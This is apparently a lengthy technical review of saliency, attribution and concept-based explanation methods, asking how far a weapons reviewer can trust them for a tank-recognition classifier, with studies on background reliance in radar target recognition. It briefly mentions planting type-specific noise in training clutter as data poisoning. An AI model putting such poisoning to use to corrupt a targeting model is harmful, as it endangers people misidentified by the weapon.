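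The gradient method removes nothing from the picture, so it needs no substitute for missing parts. However, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) points out that it describes how the output varies near the picture, not what produced the output. When the method was tried on a network that played the video game Breakout, the map highlighted the area around the ball instead of the ball itself, because moving the ball there would have changed the network's prediction most. Gradients can also vanish for features that mattered. When the confidence that a picture shows a tank is already close to 1, making the barrel slightly clearer hardly changes it, so the barrel gets almost no colour even if it was decisive.

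*Integrated gradients*, the method introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by taking the gradient at many points on the way from a blank picture to the real one. If x is the picture, x′ the blank *baseline* and f the score, pixel i receives

(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂x_i da.

In the toy example, all three parts fade in together, each at strength a. As they do, the rate for the barrel rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and averages 0.30, which is the barrel's credit. The tracks get 0.15 and the desert 0.45. The credits always add up to the difference between the real picture's score and the baseline's. They match the Shapley values here because the toy formula has a simple form, but the two methods usually give different credits on a real network.

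*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps are enough to approximate the integral within 5%. It also notes that a black image is the usual baseline for pictures and that the right choice remains an open question. The choice matters because the integral is multiplied by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel therefore gets no credit, however the model used it. This is a serious drawback for radar images, where a tank casts a black shadow that can show the outline of its gun.

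The method's inventors claimed that it was the only one to satisfy certain reasonable axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples, and they prove uniqueness from different sets of axioms. Such proofs cover how to divide credit once somebody has chosen a baseline, so a reviewer can't use them to judge whether black is a sensible stand-in for a forest. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that the method leaves out both the interactions between features and the logic the network uses.

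*Grad-CAM* works further inside the network. Many image classifiers are *convolutional*, which means that each layer slides small filters over the picture, and each filter produces a *feature map*, a coarse grid of numbers recording where its pattern occurs. According to *Grad-CAM* (2016), the method uses the gradients that flow into the last of these layers. If A_k is the map from filter k and y is the label's score, the software averages the gradient of y over all the cells of A_k to get a weight w_k. The overlay is then

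max(0, Σ_k w_k A_k).

Suppose one filter responds to long thin edges, with a value of 3 at the gun barrel and a weight of 0.2. Another responds to grainy texture, with a value of 2 on the sand and a weight of 0.5. Multiplying each value by its weight gives 0.6 for the barrel and 1.0 for the sand, so the sand gets the stronger colour. Grad-CAM therefore shows where the network detected patterns that would raise the score if they were stronger. It doesn't compare the image with a baseline picture, although it treats a pattern as missing when its filter gives zero.

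The last-layer grid that Grad-CAM uses may have only 7 by 7 cells, so one cell can contain both a gun barrel and the sand behind it. The formula also turns negative totals into zero, so the overlay leaves out anything that counted against the label. It therefore wouldn't show a reviewer whether a red cross on a vehicle's roof made the model less likely to label the vehicle as armoured. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of malaria classifiers, notes that Grad-CAM also takes its gradients at a single point, so it remains prone to the vanishing gradients that the integrated gradients method was meant to fix.

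### What a reviewer may infer

If the Shapley values describe the classifier accurately, the desert's contribution of 0.45 to the 0.9 score is enough reason to order the trials on grass. But the figure only divides up the score for one picture. It doesn't measure how often the label would change, so it doesn't predict accuracy in a forest or mean that the munition would miss half the tanks there.

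The eight scores behind the attribution are more useful than the attribution. Removing the desert lowers the confidence to 0.4 and changes the label to "other". The version with tracks and desert but no gun is the closest the adviser has to an excavator on a desert building site, and its confidence is 0.5, which favours neither label.

In a second hypothetical classifier, the three parts never reinforce each other and always add 0.30, 0.15 and 0.45. Its Shapley values are the same as the first classifier's, but its confidence is 0.60 when only the tracks and desert are showing, so the munition may attack. The reviewer can't use the attributions to tell the two classifiers apart, even though the difference could determine whether the munition attacks a person in an excavator. A tank with its barrel covered is not an excavator, so a photograph of an excavator would be a better test than either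 set of numbers.

### A source tag on photographs of horses

The best-known discovery made with an attribution method came from Lapuschkin and colleagues, who compared a deep neural network with an older design called a Fisher vector classifier. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-used benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The two classifiers were almost equally good at recognising horses, with average precision (a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks the right pictures first) of 81.60% for the neural network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

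The researchers explained both with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which passes the final score back through the network layer by layer. The method divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed, until the whole score has been distributed over the pixels. For the neural network, the resulting heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, it mostly highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a previously unnoticed source tag from the same picture archive.

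To test this, the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The neural network's answer for the horse picture barely changed when the tag was removed. Researchers call behaviour like the classifier's a *Clever Hans* effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's faces. The researchers found the tag using the overlay, but the convincing evidence that the classifier relied on it comes from editing the pictures.

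Since nobody can inspect thousands of overlays by eye, the group also wrote a program that sorts them into clusters. For horses it found four strategies: horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and the hurdles of a riding course. It also found that the supposedly sound neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the strips of plain blue that software had added at the edges to make the pictures square. Changing how the software filled those edges strongly affected the output. The researchers had missed this flaw when they looked through the overlays for all twenty classes. That might worry the buyer of the munition, because a careful human inspection of the overlays had cleared a flawed model.

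### The grass around the tanks

Military target recognition has a problem similar to the source tag. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces images of the ground from radar echoes, by day or night and in any weather. For more than 25 years, most public research on automatic target recognition (ATR) from such images has used MSTAR, an American data set covering ten vehicle types, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, a bulldozer and a lorry. Each vehicle is in the centre of its image, surrounded by grassland. Radar engineers call the echoes from the ground *clutter*. Modern networks label about 99% of the standard test images correctly.

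*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) recounts how doubts about this figure grew. In 2004 and 2005, Schumacher and colleagues warned that several recognition methods scored well by using background clutter that was the same in the training and test images. In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. When Belloni and colleagues blanked out the clutter in images given to a trained classifier, its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. When they blanked out the vehicle instead, accuracy fell to 27%.

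Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, used Shapley values to measure how much networks rely on background clutter. They divided each image into target, shadow and clutter, and calculated each region's share of the score for the correct label in eight networks. To hide a region, they filled it with faint random noise, because plain black would have looked like shadow. Clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%, and was largest in the network with the best test accuracy, 98.2%. In one small network, the vehicle's contribution was negative for four types, all armoured carriers or patrol vehicles, which means that on average the network scored the correct label higher when the vehicle was hidden.

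Brightness was part of the cause. The ratio of the vehicle's brightness to that of the grass varied by vehicle type, from about 9 decibels for the BTR-70 carrier to 17 for the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, and the pattern was nearly the same in the test images. Comparing the vehicle with the grass therefore gave a network a good clue to the type.

Shaya instead trained new networks on images with parts removed. Blanking out the central 96 by 96 pixels left only a frame of grass 16 pixels wide, yet a network trained on these frames still identified 73.3% of the vehicles, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. A network trained on the vehicle and its immediate surroundings reached 98.5%, so the vehicle is enough for identification, but a network can usually identify it from the background alone.

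This experiment measures how much information the grass contains, which can differ from how much a network uses when the image also includes the vehicle. Shaya found that SARATR-X, a large model pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 4 to 6 points higher from the background alone than a network pre-trained on photographs. He concluded that SARATR-X relies on the background more, which may be true, but he tested it on images without vehicles. The studies by Belloni and by Li and their colleagues examined networks trained on complete images, which is closer to what a reviewer needs, but their tests involved showing those networks unusual images.

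### What researchers did about it

Li and colleagues then tried to remove the brightness clue. They randomly rescaled the brightness of the grass in the images so that it no longer indicated the vehicle type, and retrained the networks. In the smallest network, the clutter share fell from 36% to 7%. In the largest, it fell only from 50% to 45%, apparently because large networks can also memorise the texture of the grass. Accuracy on the ordinary test images fell in all eight networks, in the worst case from 93% to 78%. A buyer comparing the original and retrained networks by test accuracy would therefore have chosen the originals, which relied more on grass.

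*Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that the same group then built to separate vehicles from clutter. It learns a mask that suppresses the background, and saliency maps from another network help to teach it where the vehicle is. The researchers trained it on three vehicle types in one grassland and tested it in two others. Its accuracy was 94.8%, while five existing networks without a separate step to remove the background reached 67% to 77%. Its clutter share was 15%, against 26% to 56% for the others. The new parts don't account for all of the improvement, since a version without them reached 87%, though its results varied much more between runs. The test also covered little variety in terrain, because all three sites were flat grassland.

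When the group cut out the background with a conventional program, two of the existing networks lost 5 to 7 points on a test with differently equipped T-72s. The program had also removed the shadow, which showed the outline of the tank's gun barrel. A reviewer who insisted that the model ignore everything outside the vehicle might therefore remove one of the best signs that the vehicle is a tank.

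*IRASNet* (2024) continued in the same direction and reports an improvement of more than 6% over the 2023 network on kinds of clutter absent from training, such as trees and shadows, though both sorts of method still lost accuracy on such clutter. Another remedy is to paste objects onto new backgrounds during training. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tested this on artificial images of four kinds of civilian vehicle in four settings. Most standard remedies failed almost completely. Swapping worked much better, and its remaining errors came mostly from not separating the vehicle cleanly from its background.

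An enemy with access to the training images could also plant a clue in the background deliberately. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) did this by adding noise that differed by vehicle type to the MSTAR clutter, leaving the vehicles untouched to make the change harder to notice.

### Newer radar, infrared and aerial images

Shaya repeated his experiment on a newer and much larger radar data set than MSTAR and found the same problem. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced this data set, which covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, including a city, a factory and a wood. With the vehicles removed, a network still identified the correct type 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

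He then trained networks on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on the three cluttered ones. Accuracy fell from 96.8% on held-back images of the familiar scenes to 22.8% on the cluttered ones. Networks given only a square around the vehicle scored 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the others' errors, but removing it recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. For a vehicle of typical size, about two thirds of the square was still ground, so a tighter crop might have recovered more, but background seems unlikely to account for most of the loss. If a supplier said it had removed a munition's reliance on sand, a reviewer would still need the forest trials.

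*A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) argues that Grad-CAM and related methods, which were designed for ordinary photographs, often work poorly on radar images. It proposes a version that covers the target more completely and in finer detail. Better coverage is an improvement only if the network was using the target, and on MSTAR many networks relied partly on other parts of the image.

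Attribution methods are harder to use on aerial photographs because of the size of the images and the design of the software. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) applied them to a detector that finds 15 kinds of object from above. Several methods, including one based on SHAP, needed too much memory or time to run on images of that size. Integrated gradients ran but coloured one object and left all the others of the same kind blank. This happened because the score being explained was the highest one anywhere in the image, so only the part of the image that produced it had any gradient. A reviewer looking at such an overlay of a column of ten vehicles might wrongly conclude that the detector had ignored nine of them.

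Sorting test results by condition can sometimes reveal a recogniser's weakness without a saliency map. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compared drone detectors' results by background and found that they did worst in urban scenes and in front of buildings. Buildings also produced the highest rate of false detections, partly because the detector misclassified aircraft as drones. A reviewer could use these results to set a condition of use without knowing why the failures happen.

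Some misleading cues, such as viewing angle, aren't located in any one part of an image, so an overlay can't highlight them. In a further experiment, Shaya trained a network on radar images of 30 vehicle types from two viewing angles and of 10 other types from only one. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the network recognised just 9% of the images of the ten types taken from the angle missing from their training data. It assigned 89.5% of those images to one of the 30 types it had seen from that angle. Accuracy on the ten was higher, at 22.4%, when the training data had no images of any type from that angle. Training on the 30 types from that angle had apparently taught the network to treat the look of the angle as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30. Shaya's remedy doesn't depend on explaining the network's decisions. Because the angle of each image is known, the system can refer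 an image to a human analyst whenever the nearest training images of a possible type come from a very different angle.

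## Do saliency maps and attributions describe the model truly?

The studies of horses and tanks found real flaws, but the convincing evidence came from editing, masking or retraining, not from the overlays. A reviewer would like to know how far to trust an overlay before anyone has done that work. This is hard to measure because nobody has a correct overlay to compare it with. Researchers have therefore tested the methods indirectly, by scrambling networks to see whether the maps change, planting flaws to see whether the maps reveal them, comparing methods with one another, and proving theorems about what attributions can show.

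### Maps of scrambled networks

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers erases everything it has learned. If its saliency map stays the same, the map can't have described what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The largest network they used was Inception v3, trained to recognise objects in photographs. They randomised its weights in 17 stages, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original by eye and with measures such as *rank correlation*. Rank correlation is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

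Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on its way back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were random, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. The result for integrated gradients was mixed. The signs of the credits were scrambled and the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several stages, so a person looking at the map would probably have missed the change.

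The bird remains visible because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, that difference is the picture itself, which shows through even when the gradients are noise. The researchers also ran an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Its output closely resembled several of the saliency maps. An overlay that traces a tank's hull and barrel may therefore show little more than the edges in the image.

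In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed clearly. For a handwritten zero, however, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients still highlighted the digit, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed. The methods that failed had done well on other measures of quality, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), so a supplier's good scores on those measures don't replace this test.

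*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) accepts that a map must depend on the model, but replies that the choice of task can distort the test's result. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, a map has little else to highlight, even if the network is random. The paper therefore uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determines the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object in these pictures, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. This result is encouraging for the vehicle classifier, because a tank and the sand around it also occupy different parts of the picture. But it means that a method can pass on one set of pictures and fail on another, so a buyer should run the test on pictures like those the munition will process.

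Passing the randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the model's weights. A program that ignored the picture and printed the weights as coloured dots would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to maps from its own image classifier, HiT, and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. The paper says this suggests that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the test cannot establish that.

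*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the two tests from classifiers to models that locate objects as well as label them, as many targeting models do. A buyer who has the weights can run the first test without training anything. The second requires the training images and a new round of training, so the supplier would probably have to run it.

### The husky and the flute

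A saliency map can depend on the model's weights and still leave out what a reviewer most needs to know. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a photograph of a husky with two heatmaps that look essentially the same, although one marks the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. Rudin concludes that such a map shows which part of the picture the network uses but not what it does with that part.

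She also criticises the habit of showing only the map for the correct label. Readers see the dog highlighted and feel reassured, but they never learn that the map for the flute highlights the same place. The maps could even be identical for every label while the model was always wrong. One pair of heatmaps can't show how often maps for different labels look alike, but Rudin expects it to be common because saliency maps tend to highlight edges, which are the same whatever the label.

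The reviewer of the munition could ask for a second overlay that explains the label "other", but a gradient map that ignores signs is identical for both labels, even if the classifier is excellent. This is because the classifier's two confidence scores always add up to 1, so any change that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The adviser should instead make maps for the two totals used to calculate the confidence scores. If those maps are also identical, the overlay of the turret doesn't explain why the model chose "armoured military vehicle" over "other".

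Rudin also argues that an explanation can never be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be the model itself. This standard may be too strict, since a reviewer can use a true answer to a narrow question, such as whether the label depends on sand. Her more troubling point is that a simple formula can reproduce a model's outputs while using different features. Journalists at ProPublica fitted such a formula to COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and concluded that it depended on race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. Likewise, a formula fitted to the vehicle classifier's answers on desert photographs could give weight to the sand when the classifier had used the long shadows in the same photographs.

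### Looking for a flaw that nobody suspects

The reviewer doesn't know in advance that the classifier relies on sand. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help someone without that knowledge. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a clue in the training images that identified one of the labels. In the hand X-rays, for example, every image of a child before puberty carried a particular hospital's tag. For other networks, the clue was a striped pattern or a blurred background.

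To check that the clue had worked, the researchers then counted a network as flawed if adding the clue to a clean picture moved it to the associated label more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time. A correct map for a flawed network would colour only the clue, so they measured how closely the real maps resembled such a map. They used an index of visual similarity, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and anything above 0.75 as high.

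When the tag was in the picture, the methods mostly found it. On the hand X-rays, the maps of the flawed network scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But the methods also coloured the tag when the network did not use it. This problem was worst on the dog photographs:

| Similarity to a map that colours only the tag | Network that relied on the tag | Sound network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.71 | 0.76 |
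| SmoothGrad (averages the maps of noisy copies) | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With plain gradients, the network without the flaw looked slightly more suspicious than the flawed one. Colour on the sand in a saliency map is therefore weak evidence that the vehicle classifier uses sand. It may still be worth acting on, because if it is a false alarm, the buyer has only run an unnecessary trial on grass.

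To imitate an examiner who did not know about the tag, the researchers compared the flawed network's maps with the sound network's on pictures without it. They concluded that the methods would not reveal the flaw. On the hand X-rays, the maps did differ, because three of the four methods gave similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. But an examiner with one network has no sound network to compare it with, and would not know whether its maps were normal. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the methods indicated it reliably even when the examiner knew about it. Haze or a slightly unfocused camera could have the same effect in military images.

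These results seem to conflict with the discovery of the source tag on the horse photographs, which Lapuschkin and colleagues had not suspected either. They probably found it because about a fifth of their horse photographs contained the tag, so it could appear in the maps. A reviewer is in the same position if the clue occurs in the pictures examined, but in a much worse one if the supplier sends overlays only for pictures without it. This is another reason for the buyer to draw the images at random, from the training set if possible. Sand is an easy case because it appears in nearly every desert image.

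The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without a warning about spurious features, people who saw only the classifier's predictions gave the flawed version a median of 4, while people who saw any of three kinds of explanation gave it 3, which suggests some doubt but not rejection. A warning hardly helped the people who used SmoothGrad, whose median stayed at 3. Only people who had both the warning and an explanation in terms of human concepts rejected the flawed classifier, with a median of 2.

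*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting spurious features the examiner does not suspect. It proposes a way to score how well any type of method does this, which could help an adviser choose one. The adviser would still have to judge whether a result from networks with planted flaws applies to a targeting model whose flaws arose naturally.

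### When methods disagree

An adviser who runs several methods to catch errors may find that they disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same output. The interviewees did not mind if the numbers differed, but they did mind if the methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs.

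The group then measured disagreement among six methods on four data sets. On 1,449 photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the regions of each picture in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which rate single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. The methods also disagreed on a classifier of news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words.

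Neither figure for photographs is easy to interpret. LIME and SHAP both cover the same regions, so they can share an error. Ranking single pixels is a harsh test, because two maps may highlight the same turret but order its thousands of pixels differently. Methods can also disagree without either being wrong. In the toy example of the tank, occlusion gave the barrel 0.4 and the Shapley calculation gave it 0.30, and both were correct because they measure different things. A reviewer who sees one of these figures labelled "importance" may not know what it measures.

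Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons given concerned the general merits of a method, such as its theory or how recent it was. Another third were that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better. A reviewer who chose by intuition would always pick the overlay that coloured the turret. According to the study's summary, 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving such conflicts. This figure comes from only 14 people who had met the problem in their own work, two of whom tried to measure which explanation was more faithful.

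*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with an adjustable amount of disagreement. This could make a model easier to work with, but it would also make agreement less useful as evidence, since a supplier's engineers might have trained the model so that its overlays match.

### Deleting pixels and retraining

When methods disagree, the usual way to compare them is a deletion test, which removes the pixels that a method rates highest and measures how far the model's score falls. If the score falls faster than it does when random pixels are removed, this suggests that the method has found pixels that affect the model's output. Anyone who can submit pictures to the model can run this test. As with the painted-out turret, however, the score may fall only because the altered picture is strange.

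Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called *Remove and Retrain*, which Krishna and colleagues describe. The tester removes the features that an explanation rates highest, retrains the model without them and measures how much accuracy it loses. The new network has trained on pictures with holes, so they are no longer unlike its training data. But it is a different network from the one the explanation described. Suppose the original classifier relied on sand and an attribution method correctly reported this. A network retrained without the sand could learn to use turrets and lose no accuracy, so the test would give a true explanation a low score. Retraining measures how much information the removed pixels held that the rest of the picture could not supply, much as Shaya's experiment with frames of grass did for the background. It also requires the training data, and Krishna and colleagues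 object that people often use explanations when they have no access to the underlying model.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some questions are beyond SHAP and integrated gradients however carefully an adviser uses them. Their theorem covers every method with two properties. The first is *completeness*, which means that the credits φ_j add up to the difference between the score f(x) for the picture and the average score for the baseline:

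Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)],

where X is drawn from the baseline. The second is *linearity*. If a model merely adds up separate contributions from its features, the credit for each feature must depend only on that feature's own contribution.

The second toy classifier, in which the barrel, tracks and desert never reinforce each other, shows why these properties cause trouble. Let h(d) be the desert's contribution at strength d, where 0 is plain grey and 1 is the real picture. With a grey baseline, the two properties force the desert's credit to be h(1) − h(0), which is 0.45. Now consider three ways in which the contribution might get from 0 to 0.45:

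- It reaches 0.45 at half strength and stays there.
- It stays at 0 until half strength and then climbs to 0.45.
- It climbs to 0.55 at half strength and then falls back to 0.45.

The credit is 0.45 in all three cases, but if dust makes the desert slightly fainter, the score stays the same in the first, falls in the second and rises in the third. The reviewer can't tell from the credit which will happen.

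The theorem generalises this. Suppose an examiner must decide between two hypotheses about how the score behaves when one feature changes by up to δ, for instance "the score does not change" and "the score changes". *Specificity* is the probability that the examiner accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability that the examiner rejects it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. If the examiner has only the attribution, then

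specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The two can never add up to more than 1. An examiner who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, which adds up to 1.

The theorem requires that the baseline lie outside the range of changes in question, and that the family of possible models be rich enough to include simple functions made of straight pieces joined at bends. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, LIME or occlusion, which lack completeness. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients show whether the score is sensitive to a feature, provided that the change is small enough. The credits are still accurate under the theorem, since 0.45 is the correct difference between desert and grey, but the effect of smaller changes can't be inferred from that number.

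The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might never produce such awkward networks, so the group also ran experiments on five tabular and three image data sets, with ten networks for each. They tested whether the credits predicted which way the score would move when a feature changed, and whether it would move much at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. Each image feature was a single pixel, though, and a reviewer cares about whole regions such as the background, so the image result is less damaging than it sounds. The theorem, however, also extends to groups of features.

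*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result that holds even for very simple functions, as long as they contain one group of correlated features. To avoid this problem, it proposes giving credit to groups of features instead of single ones. In the first toy classifier, the barrel and the desert together would get a separate entry showing the bonus for their joint appearance.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a more direct solution, which is to change the feature many times and read the score. They assume that the score can't change faster than some rate L. If the examiner wants to detect a change of at least ε in the score when the feature moves by up to δ, then n random trials give perfect specificity and a sensitivity of

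1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials are enough for a sensitivity of 92%. If the score can change ten times as fast, the examiner needs 57 trials to exceed 90% sensitivity. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and the group's example with ten pixels takes about 20,000 evaluations. A computer can do that quickly, but nobody can search every combination in a million-pixel photograph. The method therefore suits an adviser who already has a short list of things to vary, such as the ground, the haze and the height of the sun. An unreliable attribution may still help to draw up that list.

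### A supplier with an interest in the answer

The errors discussed so far are unintentional. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers what happens when the provider of an explanation wants a particular answer. The paper contrasts adversarial contexts, where the two sides have opposing interests, with cooperative ones, such as engineers debugging their own model, where everyone wants the most informative explanation. Its main example of an adversarial context is a bank that refuses a loan and must explain the refusal to the applicant. Because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, the bank has no incentive to reveal how its model works.

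"Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts" argues that these explanations are unsuitable in such contexts because too many are available for any one decision. The provider can choose among methods and settings, and no one can show that the chosen explanation is the wrong one. Other researchers have repeatedly shown that people can deliberately manipulate such explanations. An outside examiner can at best check that the explanation is consistent with the decision. The paper argues that an examiner with enough access to do more would do better to test the decisions directly.

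Like the bank, the supplier of the munition has a stake in the outcome and many explanations to choose from. It gets paid if the reviewer approves the weapon, and broad approval is worth more than approval for a strip of desert. Suppose it can combine four explanation methods with three baselines, and each of the twelve combinations has a 20% chance of highlighting the turret even though the classifier relies on sand. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one overlay looks right is 1 − 0.8^12, or about 93%. This can happen without dishonesty, because an engineer who believes in the product may keep adjusting the settings until the overlay looks right, and then stop.

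The comparison is less apt in other ways. A loan applicant can't inspect the bank's model or stop the bank from using it, whereas a state can make access a condition of purchase, run its own trials and decline to buy. The supplier and the state also share an interest in a munition that works, since the supplier would lose future orders after a scandal. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, assumes that people who develop and deploy military AI at least try to act in good faith, including by trying to comply with Article 36. If so, the review is closer to the cooperative case. Wood also thinks that explanations mainly help designers and troubleshooters, the people Bordt and colleagues have in mind when they describe cooperative uses.

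Engineers' good faith is a poor basis for a review, even if many of them probably act in good faith, because the review is meant to catch weapons that their makers wrongly believe to be lawful. The military office that ordered the munition may want approval as much as the supplier does, since it may have a deadline and a budget to defend. If the state develops the weapon itself, the reviewer's colleagues may be harder to contradict than a contractor would be.

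Bordt and colleagues limit their technical argument to explanations of single decisions about people, based on tabular data such as age and income. Images probably give a supplier more choices, because someone must also decide how to divide the picture and what to put in place of removed parts. The argument therefore seems to apply to overlays that the supplier selects and the reviewer only reads. It applies much less to overlays that the buyer's own advisers produce, since they have no stake in a favourable result. A buyer could limit the supplier's choices by fixing the method, the baseline and the labels to be explained before anyone sees an overlay.

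Their remark about testing decisions directly is harder to answer, because an adviser who can run the classifier on pictures of tanks on grass can see how it labels them without an overlay.

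## Can a model be explained in the concepts that the law uses?

A saliency map shows where a cue is but not what it is. A *concept-based explanation* describes what affected the output in human terms, such as "gun barrel". The reviewer must then check whether a number labelled "gun barrel" actually corresponds to gun barrels, and whether having a gun barrel in the image settles any legal question.

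### Testing a finished model for a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV (testing with *concept activation vectors*) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To use it, the adviser needs the network's weights but doesn't have to retrain the network. She could, for example, test whether gun barrels raise the vehicle classifier's score for "armoured military vehicle".

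She first collects a set of gun-barrel pictures and a set of random pictures. Thirty pictures per concept were enough in one of Kim's experiments. She runs both sets through the network and records the *activations* (the values of the units) in one layer. A simple program finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the gun-barrel activations.

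She then takes a picture x of an armoured vehicle and calculates whether moving its activations slightly in that direction would raise the total. If f(x) is the list of activations and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into the total, the result is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where ∇h lists how fast the total changes as each activation rises. Suppose the layer has two units and v is (0.6, 0.8). If the rates for one picture are 0.8 and −0.3, S is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so more "gun barrel" would raise the total. If the rates for another picture are 0.2 and −0.5, S is −0.28, and more "gun barrel" would lower it.

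Finally, she repeats this for 200 pictures of armoured vehicles and counts the positive results. If 150 are positive, the TCAV score is 150/200, or 0.75. This number means nothing by itself, because any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a direction and a score. If she uses the last layer before the totals, the rates are the same for every picture, so every concept, even a meaningless one, scores either 0 or 1.

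Kim and colleagues therefore fit the direction repeatedly, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They accept the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. They rejected "dotted" this way, although it had scored highly for zebras in one layer. But a concept can pass this test without having much influence. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is more than four standard errors above 0.5. The score also counts only whether each influence is positive or negative, so a slight influence counts as much as a decisive one. The adviser should report the scores for random concepts and for "sand" alongside the 0.75.

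TCAV did well in a test where the researchers knew the answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were correct to varying degrees. To find out whether a network relied on the picture or the caption, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps for the same networks picked the more important cue only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the researchers had only two cues to compare and knew both in advance, and TCAV can't reveal a cue that nobody thinks to test.

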